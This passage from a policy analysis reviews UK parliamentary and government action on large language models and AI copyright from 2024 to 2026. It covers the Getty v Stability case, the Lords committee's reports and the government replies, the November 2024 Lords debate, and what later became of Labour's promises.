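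The court therefore decided the case on whether the model held the works. A week later a court in Munich reached the opposite result about OpenAI's models, ruling that they had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as reproducing them. The judgments do not necessarily conflict, because the courts considered different evidence and applied different laws. A claimant in London who could extract whole works from a model might do better than Getty did.

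In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal. The Act also treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, as *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* explains. Getty argues that this covers Stable Diffusion because making the model involved copying photographs, whereas the judge's reading depends on what the finished model contains. A win for Getty could affect many foreign models on sale in Britain. The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

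Even if Getty won its appeal, that would not settle whether training in the UK without a licence is lawful. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge insisted on wording in her order to make clear that Getty had withdrawn its claim on this point and that she had not ruled on it. The committee had been right that judges might decide cases on narrow grounds. The High Court took less than three years, much less than Sherman's decade, but it did not answer the question ministers had wanted it to answer.

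Camrose had identified the underlying difficulty in 2023, when he told members that anyone intending to infringe copyright could simply train a model in another country. In the United States, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. A judge had earlier ruled that training on books could be fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. British authors whose books were in that library may have gained more from the American lawsuit than from anything that has happened in the UK.

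### The reports of March 2026

The committee returned to the subject in March 2026, under a new chair, Baroness Keeley. Lewis Silkin's *House of Lords calls for government clarity on AI and copyright* (2026) notes that the committee timed its report, *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, to come out just before the government's statutory deadline. The committee called generative AI a "clear and present danger" to British creators, according to TVBEurope's *House of Lords Committee*, and wanted the UK to become a home for AI development based on licensing.

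In 2024 the committee wrote that the legal framework was failing and might need new legislation. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026) reports that the committee later found the copyright framework neither outdated nor in need of reform, and blamed widespread unlicensed use and a lack of transparency. The change may be partly tactical, because after December 2024 "reform" had come to mean the opt-out, and defending the existing law was the simplest way to oppose it. But the Getty case makes the new position harder to maintain, because if developers can train models abroad and sell them in Britain without infringing British copyright, transparency alone will not solve rightsholders' problem.

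The government published its own report on 18 March, in which it dropped its preference for the opt-out and named no other preferred option. It said it would not change the law until it was confident that a reform would work, and proposed to gather more evidence. DLA Piper (2026) points out that this left no current proposal for a copyright exception for AI training. The accompanying assessment, the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option.

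Ministers had some reason to be cautious, as other countries were going in different directions:

| Country | Position on commercial AI training, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU members | Generally allowed with lawful access, unless the owner has opted out in a form that machines can read |
| Japan | Allowed if nobody is meant to enjoy the work's expression and the use does not unreasonably harm the owner |
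| Singapore | Allowed with lawful access |
| United States | Depends on fair use; more than 70 copyright cases reportedly started |
| India | Officials have proposed a compulsory licence, with payments that collecting societies would distribute |
| Australia | Has ruled out a mining exception |

The government's evidence also weakens the economic case on both sides. The government expected most training to take place wherever the law was most permissive, so a stricter British law might bring rightsholders little money from the largest models. It was also unsure that a looser law would attract much investment. Many British companies adapt models that others have trained abroad, and these companies are the most clearly subject to UK copyright law. A strict rule could therefore place the greatest burden on a British start-up that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand documents, and none on the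 company that trained the original on billions.

### What became of the five requests

| Request | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A government view of the law | Not met: the government has explained the rules, but not whether training without a licence breaks them |
| A definitive settlement | Not met: no new copyright law on AI training, and no preferred option |
| Control for creators, and openness about crawlers | Under review, with no legal duty on developers |
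| Better datasets and use of procurement | Partly under way through the Creative Content Exchange |
| A way to check training data | Not met: the government has promised to look at best practice |

The most progress has been on licensing, much of it by private companies. Getty announced a deal with OpenAI in June 2026. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, describes it as a display agreement, which differs from permission to train on the pictures, and asks what such deals will mean for the artists. The government decided not to intervene in this market, but it is supporting the Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace where cultural institutions and other owners can license digital collections. This is fairly close to the committee's idea of large curated datasets. The government's March summary of its licensing plans does not mention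 procurement.

The most promising step on crawlers came from the Competition and Markets Authority. In January 2026 it proposed that Google should let publishers keep their content out of its AI answers while still appearing in ordinary search results. The proposal addresses the fear that DMG Media had described to the committee, but it applies only to Google.

Rightsholders still have no general way to find out whether a developer has used their work. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but for website material, a large developer only has to list the top tenth of the domains it took content from, ranked by amount. A novelist with a small website would probably not find it listed. Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for Britain to make developers disclose the works themselves and received 10,463 signatures.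 The government replied on 27 August that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of its review of creators' control, announced in March.

By then it was hard to tell who in government was responsible for AI and copyright. In 2023 Camrose had been minister for both AI and intellectual property. When Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister in the Cabinet in July 2026, the announcement did not mention intellectual property, according to World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons committee on digital, culture, media and sport, wrote to the creative industries minister to ask which department now led on the issue. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the consultation due that summer on digital replicas of people's faces and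 voices would begin, and when the government would publish its review of creators' control. She requested answers by 30 October.

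## The government's response as a whole and the Lords debate

Conservative ministers replied to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in writing in April 2024, and a Labour minister replied in a debate that November.

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 February | The committee published its report |
| 6 February | The government published its response to the White Paper consultation |
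| 17 April | Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, sent the formal reply |
| 2 May | The committee published the reply, together with a critical letter from Baroness Stowell |
| 16 May | Donelan answered the letter |
| 4 July | Labour won the general election |
| 21 November | The Lords debated the report, and the inquiry closed |

The formal reply came about two weeks after the usual two-month target. UK Parliament lists the reply and Stowell's letter as published in the same minute, just after midnight on 2 May. It lists Donelan's answer as published on 23 May, the day after the prime minister called the election. The election left almost no time for another exchange.

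### Agreement before the reply

DSIT had already given the press a blunter answer. LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI to avoid missing out* (2024) quotes a spokesperson saying "We do not accept this", but does not specify which finding the department rejected. The spokesperson added that the UK had spent more than any other government on AI safety research. This was an odd defence, because ministers were accused of concentrating too much on safety.

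In her letter of 2 May, Stowell was pleased to find more common ground than that comment had suggested, and she welcomed the government's work on start-ups, computing and safety tests. The accompanying press notice, the House of Lords' *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, quoted only her criticism of ministers over copyright. The two sides therefore sounded further apart in public than in their letters.

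Much of the common ground between the committee and the government predated the government's reply. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had announced the £10 million for regulators and the 30 April deadline for their AI plans on 6 February, and both reappeared in the April reply. The reply's statement that some binding measures "will ultimately be required" was less of a concession than it looks, because the government had written the same about "mandatory measures" in February. Another sentence, on the need for legislation once ministers understood the risks, was almost identical in the two documents, with "country" changed to "jurisdiction" in April.

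Stowell noticed these "substantial similarities". In May, Donelan cited the February document as evidence that the government agreed with much of the report. The document does show agreement, but ministers published it only four days after the report, following a long consultation of their own. The policies the two documents share therefore can't be counted as results of the inquiry.

### How the government answered 61 points

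The committee ended its report with 61 numbered points, a little over half of them recommendations and the rest conclusions. In its reply, the government promised a response to each recommendation, then dealt with the points in eight blocks, including one for the 13 points on strategy and another for 14 on risk. Within each block, officials mostly described programmes by theme.

Grouping the points avoided some repetition, since many overlap, but it also made omissions hard to spot. In point 29, for example, the committee asked AISI to publish an assessment of the routes to a catastrophe and their warning signs. The government's answer on risk covered AISI's testing and a forthcoming international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but did not mention warning signs. The drafting was also careless in places, with "£100 for the Alan Turing Institute" appearing in a list of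 investments worth hundreds of millions of pounds.

The table below sorts the government's answers to the ten headline recommendations, using these rules:

- *Accepted* means that the government agreed to everything in the recommendation.
- *Partly accepted* means that it agreed to at least one thing the committee wanted but refused, postponed or ignored another.
- *Existing policy* means that it only described what it was already doing.
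- *Declined* means that it refused the main request.
- *Not answered* means that it wrote nothing on the subject.

Agreement counts even if ministers had announced the step before.

| Headline recommendation | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare quickly | Existing policy | Agreed that LLMs would bring great change, and pointed to its risk team and AISI |
| 2. Guard against regulatory capture | Existing policy | Pointed to a competition bill and declarations of interest |
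| 3. Treat open and closed arguments with care | Partly accepted | Agreed that any future measures should do little harm to useful open-source work, but did not promise a security review |
| 4. Rebalance towards opportunity | Existing policy | Described its approach as already proportionate and pro-innovation |
| 5. Boost opportunities | Partly accepted | Promised proposals to fill gaps in support for university spin-outs, but declined a sovereign LLM for the time being |
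| 6. Support copyright | Partly accepted | Agreed that developers should be more open about training data, but took no side on the law |
| 7. Address immediate risks | Partly accepted | Promised to consult on a cyber security code, but not to publish its risk register |
| 8. Review catastrophic risks | Partly accepted | Agreed that some binding rules would be necessary eventually, but did not mention warning signs |
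| 9. Empower regulators | Partly accepted | Promised more guidance and a review of regulators' powers, but no new powers or penalties |
| 10. Regulate proportionately | Partly accepted | Agreed on a British approach and on standards, but did not mention auditing |

By these rules, the government accepted none of the ten headline recommendations in full and declined none. This count makes the reply look more accommodating than it was, because each recommendation combines several requests and ministers could agree to the easiest. They agreed most fully where the committee had endorsed existing policy: taking a distinct British approach, not waiting for international agreement, and avoiding extensive legislation aimed solely at LLMs.

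The clearest refusal was over the sovereign LLM. More often the government just didn't respond to a request. Besides warning signs, it left these unanswered:

- ways to track open access models after release (paragraph 148)
- a staffing update for the teams supporting regulators, which the committee had specifically asked to see in the reply (paragraph 196)
- powers to suspend a model's release or order its recall (paragraph 219)
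- the use of government contracts to reward responsible suppliers (paragraph 227)

The government also took no position on the committee's conclusion that concerns about existential risk were exaggerated. It listed loss of control among the risks that AISI would test for.

Ministers who refuse a committee's request usually have to give a reason, which the committee can challenge. If their response omits the request, someone has to notice the omission before the committee can challenge it. Stowell's letter pressed Donelan on copyright, competition, regulatory capture and university funding, but not on warning signs, recall powers or government contracts. The committee should have asked again about warning signs, which its report had treated as urgent.

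### The debate of 21 November 2024

The Lords debated the report for just under two hours on a Thursday afternoon. Six of the twelve speakers had signed it. Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had since joined the committee, complained that most of the House left technology to "a small group of usual suspects". The peers agreed without a vote to "take note" of the report, so the outcome gives little indication of what the whole House thought of it.

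Baroness Stowell said the committee's assessment still looked sound after a year of hype and some disappointment. AI would neither solve all the world's problems nor cause mass unemployment. She thought the greatest danger was missing the opportunity, and noted that France had spent an estimated €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60% more than the UK. She focused on competition, proportionate regulation and copyright. She also wanted assurances that Labour would not align closely with EU rules and that any safety tests would apply only to the largest and riskiest models.

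Five speakers criticised Labour's cancellation of the Edinburgh supercomputer. Baroness Wheatcroft, a crossbencher, asked whether new borrowing rules might let the government reconsider. She also raised the sovereign LLM again, because she was uneasy about essential public services depending on a few overseas companies. Knight supported exploring a sovereign LLM, but wondered whether the UK had already "missed the boat" on the most advanced models and should instead build specialist products on other people's models.

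Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer and crossbencher, made the most concrete proposal, a set of medium-sized models trained on linked NHS records, scans and test results. NHS staff would use them free, while companies and academic researchers would pay. He thought the project could fund itself within five years. His plan has a clear purpose, which nobody had established for the committee's proposed government LLM. But it depends on patients trusting the NHS with a very sensitive use of their data, and he gave no figure for the initial investment.

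Lord Kamall, a Conservative member of the committee, was worried about organisations trusting LLMs with decisions. He warned that automated errors in healthcare could kill people, and suggested having a human on site to step in. He also thought that detailed laws written in advance could stifle innovation, but that voters would expect even libertarian politicians to act when something went wrong.

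Baroness Healy, a Labour member, said the report's criticism on copyright applied equally to her own party's new government, and repeated the report's call for stronger powers for regulators. Viscount Camrose had been the AI minister when DSIT told the press that it did not accept the committee's findings. Now in opposition, he called the report balanced and "excellent". He also said he would be happy for a single AI body to take over the central support functions, though he did not think this essential.

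### Disagreement about long-term risk

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who had not served on the committee, was the most critical of its treatment of existential risk. He said the report gave the subject only seven of its 259 paragraphs, and he quoted the committee's hope that concern would decline. He had discussed the danger with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google to speak freely about it. Hinton had said, when asked for good news, that it was a good time to be 76.

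Strasburger's best argument came from the astronomer Martin Rees, who had compared precautions against global disasters to fire insurance. People insure their houses even though they don't expect a fire, so the argument works even if the committee was right that the chance of disaster was small. But insurers can set premiums from records of thousands of fires, and nobody has such records for AI. The comparison therefore supports spending something on prevention but doesn't show how much.

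Lord Griffiths, a Labour member of the committee, said he had disagreed with its approach from early on. He recalled objecting when its specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, urged members to look at the subject positively and not dwell on the negatives. This was one member's memory more than a year later, and Wooldridge may only have been warning against hype. Even so, his advice seems to have gone beyond the technical matters that the committee described as his main role. There was no minority report, so readers could not have known that one of the signatories had these doubts.

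Knight took a position between the two sides. He agreed that the government should set out a more positive vision and that a catastrophe was not imminent, but he also thought AI could pose an extinction risk and that this required regulation. He accepted the committee's priorities for the next few years, but not the view that existential concerns were exaggerated.

Wheatcroft, by contrast, warned against a climate of fear. Closing the debate, Stowell denied that the committee had taken risk lightly, but said opportunities should drive policy, with risks reduced "as we go along". That approach is sensible for harms that people can detect and correct. Stowell did not answer Strasburger's objection that extinction allows no second attempt.

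### What Labour promised

Lord Vallance, the science minister, had been the government's chief scientific adviser under the Conservatives and had reviewed technology regulation for them in 2023. He made several commitments with a rough date or a clear test.

| What Vallance promised | What followed |
|---|---|
| Binding rules for the few companies developing the most advanced models, with AISI put on a statutory footing | No AI bill by December 2026 |
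| A formal copyright consultation "shortly" | Opened on 17 December 2024, but led to no new law on AI training |
| An AI action plan "very soon" | Published on 13 January 2025 |
| New powers for the competition regulator by January 2025 | Took effect that month |
| New AI computers in Bristol and Cambridge fully running in 2025 | The Bristol machine opened fully in July 2025 |

He gave Stowell most of the assurances she wanted on regulation. The bill would cover only a small number of developers, existing regulators would handle everything else, and the approach would be closer to the American one than to the EU's. But on mandatory safety tests, he said that AISI's voluntary model was "the correct one". This is hard to reconcile with a bill meant to build on companies' voluntary commitments. He may have meant that testing should stay voluntary while the law imposed other duties. If so, he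 was rejecting one of the committee's most important recommendations, which the Conservatives had only postponed.

Strasburger had asked what the government was doing about the danger of losing control of AI. Vallance cited three prominent scientists who disagreed about it and said that a team of officials and experts would keep monitoring the risks. Like Donelan, he did not adopt the committee's word "exaggerated".

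### How much the change of government mattered

The largest formal change was the promise of a bill, since the Conservatives had given no date for legislation, but it made little difference in practice. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) describes AI legislation as conspicuously absent from the government's programme of 13 May 2026. One of the programme's 37 bills would let businesses test AI products under a temporary relaxation of existing rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). This bill is closer to Stowell's emphasis on opportunity than to the binding duties Vallance had described.

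Copyright policy changed faster, with the consultation opening less than four weeks after the debate, although Labour's preferred option soon met the same opposition as the Conservatives' plan. The two governments gave nearly the same answers on competition and sector regulators, and relied on the same legislation. The election changed ministers' promises more than their actions on the committee's requests.

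### Later use of the report

Ministers and regulators seem to have rarely cited the report after the debate. Stowell told the House she was pleased that the government had taken up some of the committee's suggestions on the AI risk register. But ministers had announced a consultation on the register four days after the report, so the committee could have influenced only the register's details at most. In 2026 other parliamentary committees asked for some of the same powers over AI developers as the Lords committee had, but they may have been responding to the same problems without relying on its report.

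The committee made more use of its own report, opening an inquiry in September 2024 into how British AI and creative technology companies could grow, a problem the report had raised. The inquiry ran until June 2025, and during it Clark and Bryant (2024) wrote to Stowell on behalf of two departments (*Joint letter to the Chair from Feryal Clark MP*).

The committee's influence is clearest in the publication of advisers' interests, which DSIT began after Stowell's letters about Ian Hogarth. In January 2025, Clark (2025) told Parliament in *Matt Clifford* that the prime minister's new AI adviser had declared his interests and agreed on measures to deal with any conflicts, and that the government had published both on its website. This was close to what the committee had requested in paragraph 57, although journalists later questioned whether the list of interests was complete.
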